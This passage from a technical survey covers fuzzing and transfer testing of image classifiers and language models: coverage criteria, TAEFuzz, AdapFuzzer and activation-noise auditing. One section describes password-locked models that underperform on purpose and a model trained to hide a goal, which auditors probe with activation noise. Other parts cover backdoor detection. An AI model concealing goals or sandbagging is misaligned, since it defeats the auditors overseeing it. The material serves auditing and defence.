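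The rule for choosing seeds matters more than one might expect. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, started from every test picture that a network labelled correctly and measured how many of these pictures led to at least one error. *TensorFuzz* (2018), one of the first fuzzers for neural networks, chooses among the five newest pictures in its queue and one random one, so it mostly keeps altering descendants of the same few originals. Only 7.0% of the starting pictures contributed an error. *DeepHunter* (2018) lowers a picture's chance of selection each time it is chosen:

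$$P(s) = \max\left(1 - \frac{g(s)}{\gamma},\; p_{\min}\right)$$

Here g(s) is the number of times the fuzzer has already mutated picture s, γ controls how fast the chance falls, and p_min keeps it above zero. This raised the share to 64.6%. A cap of 100 mutations per original picture raised the share to 77.6%, but made almost no difference on photographs of house numbers.

Universal patterns largely avoid this problem, because a fuzzer can try each one once on every seed before it has to choose favourites.

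### Recognising an error without a label

A fuzzer generates images that have no labels, so it needs another way to recognise wrong answers. Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and reports any disagreement. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes this as a pseudo-oracle, a substitute for a reference that supplies the right answer. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied differential testing to neural networks by searching for inputs on which similar networks disagree.

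A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong but doesn't show which one. The tester also has to run several networks, and *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) notes that this keeps the approach from scaling to state-of-the-art networks.

A worse problem is that transferred perturbations tend to fool several networks at once. If a pattern makes both VGG-16 and VGG-19 label a bus "brain coral", their outputs match and differential testing detects no error. It may miss a larger share of the errors caused by perturbations that transfer better.

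Metamorphic testing needs only the target. It relies on a rule about how the output should behave when the input changes, such as "faint noise shouldn't change the label". *DLFuzz* (2018) reports an error when the altered picture gets a different answer from the original. (Its full title calls this "differential" fuzzing, although it compares one network's answers to two inputs.) Zhang and Sui write the rule in terms of the scores. If c* is the original label and f_c is the score for category c, then

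$$\min_{c \neq c^*}\left(f_{c^*}(\tilde{x}) - f_c(\tilde{x})\right) > 0$$

must hold. When the target returns scores, the left side also measures how close a picture is to failing, so a fuzzer could keep pictures with a small margin and try further patterns on them.

*DeepHunter* uses mutations meant to preserve what a viewer sees in the picture. Vekariya and colleagues use fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness. They don't limit how much any one pixel can change, because such a limit would exclude realistic weather and lighting.

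### Neuron coverage

Fuzzers for ordinary software keep inputs that run new lines of code. This doesn't work for a neural network, where practically every picture runs the same code. *DeepXplore* therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t. For a set of neurons N and a set of test inputs T,

$$\text{NC} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

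*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a network of six neurons to illustrate why a coverage figure means little without the activation threshold, t. One input activates four of the neurons at t = 0, for 67% coverage, but only one at t = 0.75, for 17%.

*DeepXplore* follows the gradient of an objective that rewards both disagreement between networks and newly activated neurons. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of randomly chosen inputs, and 33.2% higher than ordinary adversarial ones. *DLFuzz* also maximises coverage but needs only one network. *TensorFuzz* compares activations as a group and treats an input as new if its activations are far from any it has stored. *DeepHunter* offers six coverage criteria. The well-known k-multisection coverage criterion divides the range of values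 that each neuron took during training into k parts and counts how many parts the tests reach.

### Does coverage predict faults?

To test this, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two gradient-based attacks by adding a term that spreads activation across more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attack's success in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative one in 33. In 44 results, higher coverage went with less natural pictures.

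The added term competes with the attack's main objective, so it's unsurprising that the attack succeeds less often. But a fuzzer guided by coverage makes the same tradeoff, and these results suggest that it's usually a bad one.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that in the early successes, the search for adversarial inputs probably found the faults, and high coverage merely accompanied it. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022)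 reports that the coverage-guided method was less effective in that comparison.

Newer criteria also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one, which measures how widely a layer's activations vary. Two tests that give a neuron the values +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test was removed. The criterion's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the variance, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%.

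The choice of coverage criterion also seems to make little difference to the results. Vekariya and colleagues tested seven criteria with three seed-selection rules on four image datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. All seven criteria led to similar coverage, and retraining on the errors found with each helped about equally. But running time ranged from about two hours on average for the fastest criterion to more than two days for k-multisection coverage. Every configuration used coverage guidance, so the experiment can't show that any of the seven helped.

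A black-box tester can't measure neuron coverage on the target at all. On this evidence, that is a small loss.

### TAEFuzz: generating tests on a source network

*TAEFuzz* (Ji, Huang et al., 2025) generates test images entirely on source networks and then runs them on the target. It is a fuzzer in a loose sense, because only the source networks' gradients guide the choice of images, and the target's outputs don't influence which image comes next.

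The main addition to the momentum attack is a new way of averaging gradients. An earlier method, VMI, also samples random neighbours of the current picture and uses their gradients to steady the direction of each step, but it draws all the neighbours from noise of one size. Ji and colleagues suspected that such neighbours are too much alike, so they use N = 6 sizes of noise, or radii, with M = 10 neighbours at each:

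$$n_{t,r} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\nabla J(x_t + P_{r,j},\, y)}{\|\nabla J(x_t + P_{r,j},\, y)\|_1}, \qquad n_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac{n_{t,r}}{\|n_{t,r}\|_1}$$

P_{r,j} is the jth random noise pattern at radius r. According to the published algorithm, the noise ranges from about ±1.4 brightness levels at the smallest radius to ±8.6 at the largest. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every neighbour equal weight, so the few with the steepest loss don't dominate the average. The attack then takes ten momentum steps, using n_t instead of the single gradient.

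Ji and colleagues used three Inception networks, three ResNets and four adversarially trained Inception networks. The table gives average success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, nearly all of which the networks labelled correctly without noise. The source network is Inception v3, and the noise budget is ε = 16 unless stated otherwise. The "three earlier methods" blur the gradient, resize the picture and scale its brightness.

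| Attack computed on Inception v3 | Five other ordinary networks | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 38.8% | 12.9% |
| Neighbours at one radius (VMI) | 63.7% | 29.7% |
| Neighbours at six radii | 86.4% | 62.7% |
| Six radii with smoothness limit, ε = 32 | 79.5% | 48.6% |
| One radius plus three earlier methods | 85.7% | 76.0% |
| Six radii plus three earlier methods | 93.0% | 90.1% |

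Varying the radius more than doubles the success rate on the adversarially trained networks. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, because the method uses 60 neighbours per step where VMI used 20, and it takes three times as long. Running VMI with 60 neighbours would have shown whether it does. Ji and colleagues also chose the number of radii and neighbours by testing on eight of the table's target networks, which a tester with no access to the target couldn't do. This probably matters little, since the same settings also worked well with three other sources.

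The baselines are all gradient-based attacks. Ji and colleagues leave out coverage-guided fuzzers, citing an earlier study in which a plain iterative attack found 4.5 times as many errors as *DeepHunter*. They also leave out random noise and fixed textures, so the results don't show how much the source network improves on a Perlin pattern.

### The smoothness limit and the 46.1%

Noise is easiest to see in smooth parts of a picture, such as the sky. Ji and colleagues therefore let each pixel value vary only between its neighbours' lowest and highest values. If a sky pixel has the value 200 and its neighbours range from 198 to 203, it can go down by 2 or up by 3. Next to a dark roof with values around 60, the same pixel could go down by the full budget. The perturbation ends up mostly along edges, as it does with Warnecke and Rieck's Sobel filter.

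This limit restricts the attack, so Ji and colleagues doubled the budget to 32 to compensate. For Inception v3, the total absolute change was still 27% smaller than with VMI, and the Euclidean length was about the same. The perturbations in the table are therefore fairly comparable in overall size, though not in the largest change to one pixel.

The abstract says that TAEFuzz can discover "up to 46.1% more errors". That figure is a difference in percentage points. It comes from a test in which the attack used five ordinary networks as sources and had to make an adversarially trained Inception v3 give a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. The best earlier method succeeded on 2.1% of the pictures, and TAEFuzz with the smoothness limit succeeded on 48.2%, which is 23 times as many. Without the limit, TAEFuzz succeeded on 73.3%, a larger gain than the one quoted in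 the abstract.

For a fuzzer that accepts any wrong label, the improvement is smaller. With one source network, the largest gain over the best baseline on ImageNet was 37.1 points. With four source networks and all the earlier methods combined, the gain was at most 5.6 points, because the best baseline already succeeded on more than 90% of the pictures.

### Repairing the target with a denoiser

TAEFuzz also includes a repair step that doesn't require access to the target's weights. It trains a second network to remove the perturbations from each input before it reaches the target. Perturbations that transfer well contain large, coarse blotches, so training this second network on ordinary random noise wouldn't be enough.

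Making thousands of transferable attacks is slow. Ji and colleagues made 1,000 and recombined them. They take two attacked pictures a and b, subtract the clean originals a° and b° to isolate the perturbations, and add a mixture of the two to a new photograph x:

$$\tilde{x} = \text{clip}\left(x + \varphi\,(a - a^\circ) + (1-\varphi)(b - b^\circ)\right)$$

This produced 10,000 training pictures. With the denoiser, accuracy stayed above 85% against the combined attacks from a single source and above 70% against attacks from several sources. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 0.08 points, compared with 4 to 10 points for four other defences that process the input.

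The test attacks came from the same family as the training attacks, and none was designed to get past the denoiser. An attacker who knows about the denoiser could put a similar one in front of the source network and compute the attack through both. Testing the repaired network against such attacks would show whether the repair removes the weakness or only this kind of noise.

### AdapFuzzer: a generator as the mutation engine

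*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) uses extra networks in two places. To choose varied seeds, it measures how different two pictures are with two small ResNets trained on ImageNet, one emphasizing shape and the other texture. The fuzzer draws 20 candidates, finds each one's distance to the nearest picture already in the queue, and adds the candidate with the largest distance. It repeats this until the queue holds 100 pictures. These ResNets have no connection to the target, so a black-box tester could use them too.

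To mutate a picture, the fuzzer gives it to a generator network, which returns a perturbation. The generator's training rewards perturbations that are small, that another network classifies as natural, and that lower the target network's confidence in its original answer. Because this training uses the target, the perturbations aren't transferred, even though the generator is a separate network. Testing transfer would require training the generator on a source network and using the target only for the final test.

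Dan and colleagues compared the number of errors found with three older fuzzers and the one-step gradient attack:

| Network tested | Best of the four other methods | AdapFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 26.4 | 38.3 |
| LeNet-4 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| LeNet-5 | 30.4 | 50.1 |
| VGG-16 | 211.3 | 20.5 |
| VGG-19 | 211.4 | 465.2 |
| ResNet50 | 365.4 | 742.2 |

AdapFuzzer finds the most errors on five of the six networks and reaches the highest neuron coverage on all six. The VGG-16 figure is so different from the others that it may be a misprint, but it is not discussed in the text. According to the text, the new seed selection finds 13 times as many errors on average and up to 200 times as many, but the largest ratio in the corresponding table is 4.6 and most are below 1.5. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for the method.

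### A fuzzer with a library of borrowed patterns

A simple fuzzer for a black-box target could draw on a library of universal patterns from several source networks. The pseudocode below tries each chosen pattern together with a control of the same size:

```
library = universal patterns from several source networks,
          scaled to the same budget
seeds   = pictures that the target labels correctly
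for each pattern p:
    tried[p] = hits[p] = control_hits[p] = 0

repeat until the query limit:
    x = a random picture from seeds
    p = a pattern from library, drawn in proportion to
        (hits[p] + 1) / (tried[p] + 2)
    r = p with its pixels in random order      # the control

    tried[p] += 1
    if target(clip(x + p)) != label(x):
        hits[p] += 1
        save x, p, the source of p, and the new label
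    if target(clip(x + r)) != label(x):
        control_hits[p] += 1

for each source network:
    report total hits and total control_hits, divided by total tried
```

Shuffling the pixels destroys the stripes or blotches but keeps every value. The shuffled control therefore has the same largest change and PSNR as the pattern, apart from small differences due to clipping. The three colour values of each pixel stay together, so grey stripes produce a grey control. A phase-scrambled copy could also control for spatial frequency.

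The fuzzer starts by choosing all patterns with equal probability and gradually favours those that work. A pattern with 30 hits in 100 tries has a weight of about 0.30, and one with 5 hits has a weight of 0.06, so the fuzzer tries the better one five times as often. Some patterns will do well at first by luck, so the tester should rerun the best ones, with their controls, on pictures the fuzzer hasn't used. Every mutation starts from an original photograph, so changes don't add up beyond the budget.

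A few Perlin and Gabor textures in the library would show whether the source networks contribute anything that a formula couldn't.

### How many faults did it find?

Vekariya and colleagues list 1,539,109 failing inputs from fuzzing, but these come from only 54,019 starting pictures, or about 28 per picture. Many are probably the same mistake repeated with slightly different noise.

Suppose that the fuzzer above has found 400 changed answers, each on a different photograph. If all 400 new labels are "window screen", the target may have a single weakness, such as treating any fine mesh as a window screen. Harel-Canada and colleagues measure how evenly a test suite's answers are spread with Pielou's evenness, which comes from ecology. With pᵢ as the share of answers that have label i, and k possible labels,

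$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{evenness} = \frac{H}{\ln k}$$

Ecologists also use e^H, the number of equally common species that would give the same H. For a network with 1,000 labels:

| New labels of the 400 pictures | H | Evenness | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "window screen" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 360 "window screen", 40 others once each | 0.69 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 40 labels, ten times each | 3.69 | 0.53 | 40 |

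The pictures in the middle row have 41 different labels, but they are spread about as widely as if there were only two.

Labels are still an imperfect guide to faults. The many wrong labels that a single Gabor pattern produces probably come from one general sensitivity to stripes. Conversely, 400 pictures labelled "window screen" could include some that fail because of fine stripes and others because of a checkerboard. The pseudocode saves both the pattern and the label because grouping failures by both would separate these cases.

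A stricter test is to train a denoiser on the failures from one pattern, then run the target again on all 400 pictures after denoising them. If failures from the other patterns disappear too, they probably had a common cause, unless the denoiser has just blurred away all fine detail. By this standard, many of the errors that TAEFuzz finds may come from one weakness, since a single denoiser trained on 1,000 attacks corrected most of them.

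## Do perturbations of internal activations transfer between networks?

A tester with access to the target network's internals can add noise to its activations instead of its inputs. But a direction taken from another network usually has little effect there, even if the two networks give the same answers. The tester first has to translate the direction into the target's coordinates, which normally requires recording activations in both networks.

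### What activation noise can reach

Suppose a network computes g(h(x)), where h is the part up to some layer and g is the rest. As in the singular-vector method, an input perturbation δ changes that layer's activations by about J(x)δ, where J is the Jacobian of h. An activation perturbation can add any vector v to h(x). Input noise is therefore a special case of activation noise, as Ren, Luo and Li (2026) point out in *APEX*. For instance, ResNet50's first layer turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 outputs. Because the layer is linear, changes to the image can move those outputs in at most 150,528 independent directions, or 19% of the total, while activation noise can move them in all 802,816.

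Some of the failures caused by activation noise could never occur with a real input, so it is better for studying how a network is organised than for estimating how often it will fail in use. The tester also has to change the network's activations while it runs, which the owners of commercial models don't normally allow.

### Small and large noise in a classifier

Ren and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise ξ of strength σ after every activation function φ:

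$$\tilde{a}_\ell = \varphi(z_\ell) + \sigma\,\xi_\ell$$

They run the same picture through the network many times and record how often each label comes up. A picture's "escape noise" is the smallest σ at which its original label comes up in at most half of the runs.

On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, typical pictures had high escape noise, and unusual pictures that the network had probably memorised had low escape noise. Escape noise can be measured with one network, whereas measuring memorisation directly requires training many. But input noise shows similar trends, so this result alone wouldn't justify asking for access to the network's internals.

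Ren and colleagues provide better evidence from networks they trained on CIFAR-10 after giving some of the pictures random labels. Average escape noise fell as the share of random labels rose. Noise in the input or the weights showed no consistent relationship with that share.

With large noise, the picture stops mattering. The network's final scores have the form

$$s(x) = \sigma u + e(x)$$

where u depends on the weights and the noise but not on the picture, and e(x) stays below a fixed limit however large σ becomes. Dividing all the scores by σ doesn't change which is highest, and e(x)/σ shrinks towards zero. Beyond some σ, a given draw of the noise therefore produces the same label for every picture. The distribution of labels over many draws then describes the network itself.

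Large activation noise can reveal a backdoor, a weakness that somebody plants by tampering with the training pictures so that the network gives a chosen label whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears. In tests with five kinds of backdoor, this noise made backdoored networks give the chosen label in the vast majority of runs, while clean networks spread their answers over many labels. Ordinary input noise didn't single out the backdoor's label. The signal was weaker in vision transformers. The mathematics guarantees only that the picture stops affecting the answer, so the dominance of the backdoor's label is an experimental finding.

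### Does structure matter inside a language model?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated one such vector in a random direction and found that the model's predictions for the next token barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial vector with realistic statistics, the predictions changed immediately. Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that models with random weights have no such plateaus, and that the boundaries between plateaus sharpen with training and model size.

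A change towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than a random change of the same size. This looks like the advantage of stripes over random noise in pictures, but Heimersheim later became less confident in the result because the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference. Random directions that treat all coordinates alike had much less effect than random directions with the same correlations as real activations, so using only the first kind as a baseline would exaggerate the value of structure.

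Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a test that depends less on how sensitive each direction is. They estimated feature directions by subtracting average activations for sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then mixed two directions and measured how large the mixture had to be to leave the plateau. If each direction alone leaves the plateau at size 1, and a and b are the two components of a mixture that just leaves it, their model is

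$$a^p + b^p = 1$$

At p = 2 this is a circle, and an even mixture also leaves the plateau at size 1. At a higher p, an even mixture leaves the plateau only at the larger size 2^(1/2 − 1/p), so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for the estimated features, so an even mixture had to be about 5% larger. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for average differences between randomly paired real activations. The effect is small, but estimated features had a p above 2 in all six language models tested. The effect may be larger for the features the models really use, since the estimates are approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the directions moved away from the features.

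The structure of noise can also matter when it is added during training. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) recorded how attacks on pictures of clothing changed the activations in one layer of a small convolutional network. They then retrained the later layers on clean pictures while adding noise with the same correlations between units. Under a gradient-based attack with ε = 0.10, or 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy was 54% with correlated noise in the second layer, 37% with noise that kept each unit's variance but dropped the correlations, and 26% with equal, independent noise in every unit.

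The total variance was the same in all three cases, so the noise's structure explains the difference. But in the first layer, dropping the correlations raised accuracy from 49% to 56%. Noise modelled on one gradient-based attack helped against others, but noise modelled on one natural change, such as motion blur, did little against other natural changes.

### Fuzzing a language model to find hidden behaviour

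In language model auditing, "fuzzing" means adding noise to a model's weights or activations instead of its inputs. Auditors sample many answers from the noised model and look for information that it normally withholds. They hope that consistently withholding information takes more precise computation than revealing it, so that noise disrupts the withholding first.

The results so far are mixed. When researchers added random vectors to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, at an early layer, the model's explanations mentioned more often that it had relied on a hint in a maths question. The noise also partly overrode an instruction to do arithmetic badly, although the effect was weaker when the model reasoned step by step. Vectors optimised to change the model's later activations elicited mentions of the hint more efficiently than random ones.

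A harder test uses "password-locked" models, which researchers train to solve maths problems well only when the prompt contains a password. Random activation noise did not help when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled its tokens instead, even the best of 100 random vectors helped only slightly. In a separate experiment on a password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B, an optimised vector raised the score on a maths benchmark from 3% to 23%. Optimised vectors may well be better than random noise here too, though the test of random noise used only 32 problems.

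In one audit, auditors questioned a model with a hidden goal acquired in training about its behaviour, while adding a single random vector to its middle-layer activations at every token. At the best noise strength they tried, the model disclosed the goal in about 0.7% of responses, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. A batch of 100 responses has about a 50% chance of containing at least one disclosure at the 0.7% rate, compared with about 14% at a rate of 0.15%. But noise also produces many false statements, and an auditor who doesn't already know the goal has to recognise the true one. Running the same test on a model without the goal would show how often the same statement appears by chance.

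The low rate may not generalise. The model had been trained specifically not to reveal the goal, so it may have avoided doing so more by reflex than by planning. Noise might disrupt a model more if it keeps a secret by reasoning about it. The auditors also tried only one kind of activation noise, and other layers or separate noise for each token might have worked better. In an earlier comparison of several methods, fuzzing was the most effective at identifying which of two models had been trained to misbehave, when both gave the same answers to the available inputs.

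### Why a direction from one network fails in another

Reusing a vector from another model would avoid the work of optimising one for every new model, but the numbering of a network's units is arbitrary. Swapping two channels in one layer, along with the matching weights in the next, leaves every output unchanged. Two networks might both have a detector for vertical stripes, in channel 5 of one and channel 40 of the other. Stripes in the picture excite both detectors, but raising the activation of channel 5 excites the stripe detector in the first network and something unrelated in the second.

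Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, work out a simple case. One network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its activations and w its output weights. The other has rotated activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, which cancel the rotation. The networks agree on every input, so any input perturbation has exactly the same effect on both. Adding δ to the activations, however, changes the first output by w · δ and the second by

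$$w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

Suppose δ is the most effective perturbation for the first network and Q is a random rotation in H dimensions. The effect of δ on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, then has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H. For H = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a typical effect is 1.6% of the original and has the opposite sign half the time.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but experiments on them give a similar result. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Universal perturbations of the input worked about as well on the other networks as on the network they came from, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the activations worked on the network they came from but mostly failed on the others. Perturbations of first-layer activations sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks'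 early layers had diverged less.

Language models showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors that change a model's behaviour when placed before the vectors for the text. These vectors mostly failed on independently trained models but often worked on other versions of the same Llama model that had received different additional training. For the same text, the activations of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. By a measure that ignores rotations, however, the similarity between some independent models was as high as 0.99. These models may therefore have much the same structure in different coordinates. If so, a suitable map could make a direction transfer between them.

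### Mapping a direction into the target

The simplest map is linear. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) run both models on the same texts and record the source's activations h_S(x) and the target's activations h_T(x). They then look for the matrix A and the offset b that minimise the average error:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}_x \left\|A\,h_S(x) + b - h_T(x)\right\|_2$$

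A direction d is the difference between two activations. Mapping both ends and subtracting gives

$$\left(A(h_S+d)+b\right) - \left(A h_S+b\right) = A d$$

The offset cancels, so the mapped direction is Ad. (Bello and colleagues' own formula is Ad + b, which adds the same shift to every direction.)

They used the map to move "steering vectors", directions that push a model towards a certain behaviour, from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, the mapped vectors affected the larger model much as its own vectors did. The two models belong to the same family and split text into tokens the same way, so this is weak evidence about unrelated models.

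*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the output weights, which turn each model's final activations into a score for every token, so it doesn't need to record activations. After mapping, steering vectors from two smaller Llama 3 models had similar effects on an 8-billion-parameter one in most cases. The tester still needs the target's weights to fit the map and has to change the target's activations to use the mapped vectors.

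In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used two smaller models to compute directions associated with unsafe tool calls, meaning requests to software that would help carry out a harmful task. Using only harmless inputs, they fitted a linear map from each smaller model to a larger one. They then mapped each direction without the offset and subtracted the result from the larger model's activations. Unsafe calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B, while random directions of the same strength changed the rates by at most 1.63 points.

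This is good evidence that a mapped direction can have an effect beyond generic disruption, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The reduction in Llama-3.1-70B ranged from about 12 to 39 points, depending on which AI model graded the responses. When Bonás and colleagues reversed the sign of the direction, a control computed from shuffled labels changed that model's rate more than the mapped direction did. They also used the larger models' own responses to choose how strongly to apply the direction.

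The tester also has to decide which layers to connect. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, studied 42 pairings of seven language models and found that each target layer corresponds to a band of neighbouring source layers. For models of similar size, their learned map scored 0.83 on a retrieval measure, where higher is better, compared with 0.54 for separate linear maps between layers at the same relative depth. A version of their method limited to one-to-one layer pairs scored 0.73, so most of the improvement came from parts of the method other than many-to-many matching.

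### Do language models share overlaps between unrelated features?

A tester can't apply any of these mapped directions without access to the target's internals. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tried instead to transfer patterns of interference between features. Language models seem to have more features than dimensions, so some feature directions overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others.

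Gong and colleagues looked for pairs of features that overlap but have unrelated meanings, such as locations and data types in programming languages, in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They found these pairs with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Before a larger model's prompt, they then added short texts that activate one feature, and measured how often this raised tokens related to the other feature into the model's 30 most likely predictions. Each cell below gives the success rate for texts chosen from strongly overlapping features, followed by the rate for random texts.

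| Larger model | Locations | Numbers | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% / 18.2% | 31.9% / 30.6% | 20.1% / 17.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.7% / 10.7% | 29.9% / 27.2% | 20.4% / 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2% / 24.5% | 8.9% / 7.1% | 48.2% / 42.2% |

The chosen texts did better than random texts in all nine comparisons, but by at most six percentage points, and several other types of feature showed no clear advantage. Gong and colleagues also changed the larger models' activations directly, with much stronger effects. They took only the feature pairs and their associated tokens from the small models and recomputed the vectors from each target's own gradients. This requires access to the target's internals, although the paper describes these models as "black-box". Adding texts needs no such access, but it perturbs the input. On this evidence, a black-box tester can use another model's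 activations to choose inputs, but with only a small gain over random texts.

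## What do transfer results show about a black-box system's robustness?

If adding a faint pattern makes a target network mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly, the target has a weakness, whichever network the pattern came from. If none of the patterns changes a label, the tester has learned only that those patterns don't work on pictures like the ones tested. How informative that result is depends on the choice of patterns, and recent studies show that a tester who chooses source networks poorly can miss most of a target's weaknesses.

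### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a tester adds fresh random noise to each of n randomly chosen pictures, and no label changes. If the noise changes a label with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 3,000 pictures, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 3/n, where n is the number of pictures. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound only to 0.16%, but it would prove that failures are possible.

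The formula assumes independent trials, but 3,000 trials could be 100 noise patterns on each of 30 pictures. In the Gabor noise experiments by Co and colleagues, random noise mostly changed the labels of the same minority of photographs, so repeated trials on one picture add little information. In the extreme case, where the outcome depends only on the picture, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

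The bound also applies to only one distribution of noise. Random noise that moves each of 150,528 pixel values up or down by the full budget can produce 2^150,528 patterns. The pattern from a one-step gradient attack is normally one of them, and an adversary with a gradient can compute it in one pass, though random sampling will almost certainly never produce it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Inception v3 withstood random noise fairly well but failed on nearly every picture under an attack that used its own gradients.

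A tester can extend the bound to an adversary with a limited choice of patterns. The tester tries every pattern in a fixed library of 100 on each of 3,000 pictures, and counts a picture as a failure if any pattern changes its label. If there are no failures, the 0.1% bound holds even for an adversary who picks the best pattern in the library for each picture, but it doesn't cover patterns outside the library.

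### Why averages hide weaknesses

Suppose patterns from three source networks fool a target on 10%, 25% and 40% of pictures. The mean is 25%, but an adversary who has all three sources can use whichever one works on a given picture. If pᵢ is the rate for source i, the share of pictures fooled by at least one source lies between

$$\max_i p_i \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\; \sum_i p_i\right)$$

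In this example, the share of pictures on which at least one source succeeds ranges from 40%, if the two weaker sources succeed only on pictures where the strongest also does, to 75%, if no two sources succeed on the same picture. If the sources succeeded independently, it would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 59.5%. The tester can't tell from the three rates which case applies, so they have to save the result for every picture and source.

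Some researchers report accuracy under the strongest single attack, which is a much stricter measure than the mean. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested a defence against attacks from 24 public models, using 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, the defended network kept 62% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network. An adversary who chooses a different source for each picture could still reduce accuracy further. Because the defence was designed to resist attacks from public models, a tester who uses only well-known public sources may overestimate the robustness of a target like this.

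If a picture counts as a failure when any pattern fools the network, more pictures will fail by luck as the number of tries grows. In tests by Co and colleagues, 1,000 tries with random noise nearly doubled the share of pictures that a network mislabelled at least once. The random control should therefore get as many tries per picture as the transferred patterns do.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

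Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much the choice of source matters. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. There was one detector for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated pictures. Each detector served as a source for the other 59, giving 3,540 source–target pairs.

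They attacked 2,000 manipulated pictures with ε = 8, using two methods. An attack succeeded if the target flagged the picture as manipulated before the attack and accepted it as real afterwards. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks. CW-EOT slightly rotates, shifts and rescales the picture at random while computing the perturbation, so that the result doesn't depend on exact positions. Both methods fooled the source model they were computed on for more than 99% of pictures on average, so failure on the source doesn't explain weak transfer.

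Two detectors with the same design may also share their training data, which makes a simple comparison misleading. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that were alike in their other recorded properties. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
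| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of manipulated pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The best source for a target therefore depends on the attack. A tester who matches the target's design but not its pretraining would do fairly well with AutoAttack but lose much of CW-EOT's strength. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same design have similar decision boundaries, and that shared data leads different designs to rely on similar cues. They didn't measure the boundaries or the cues.

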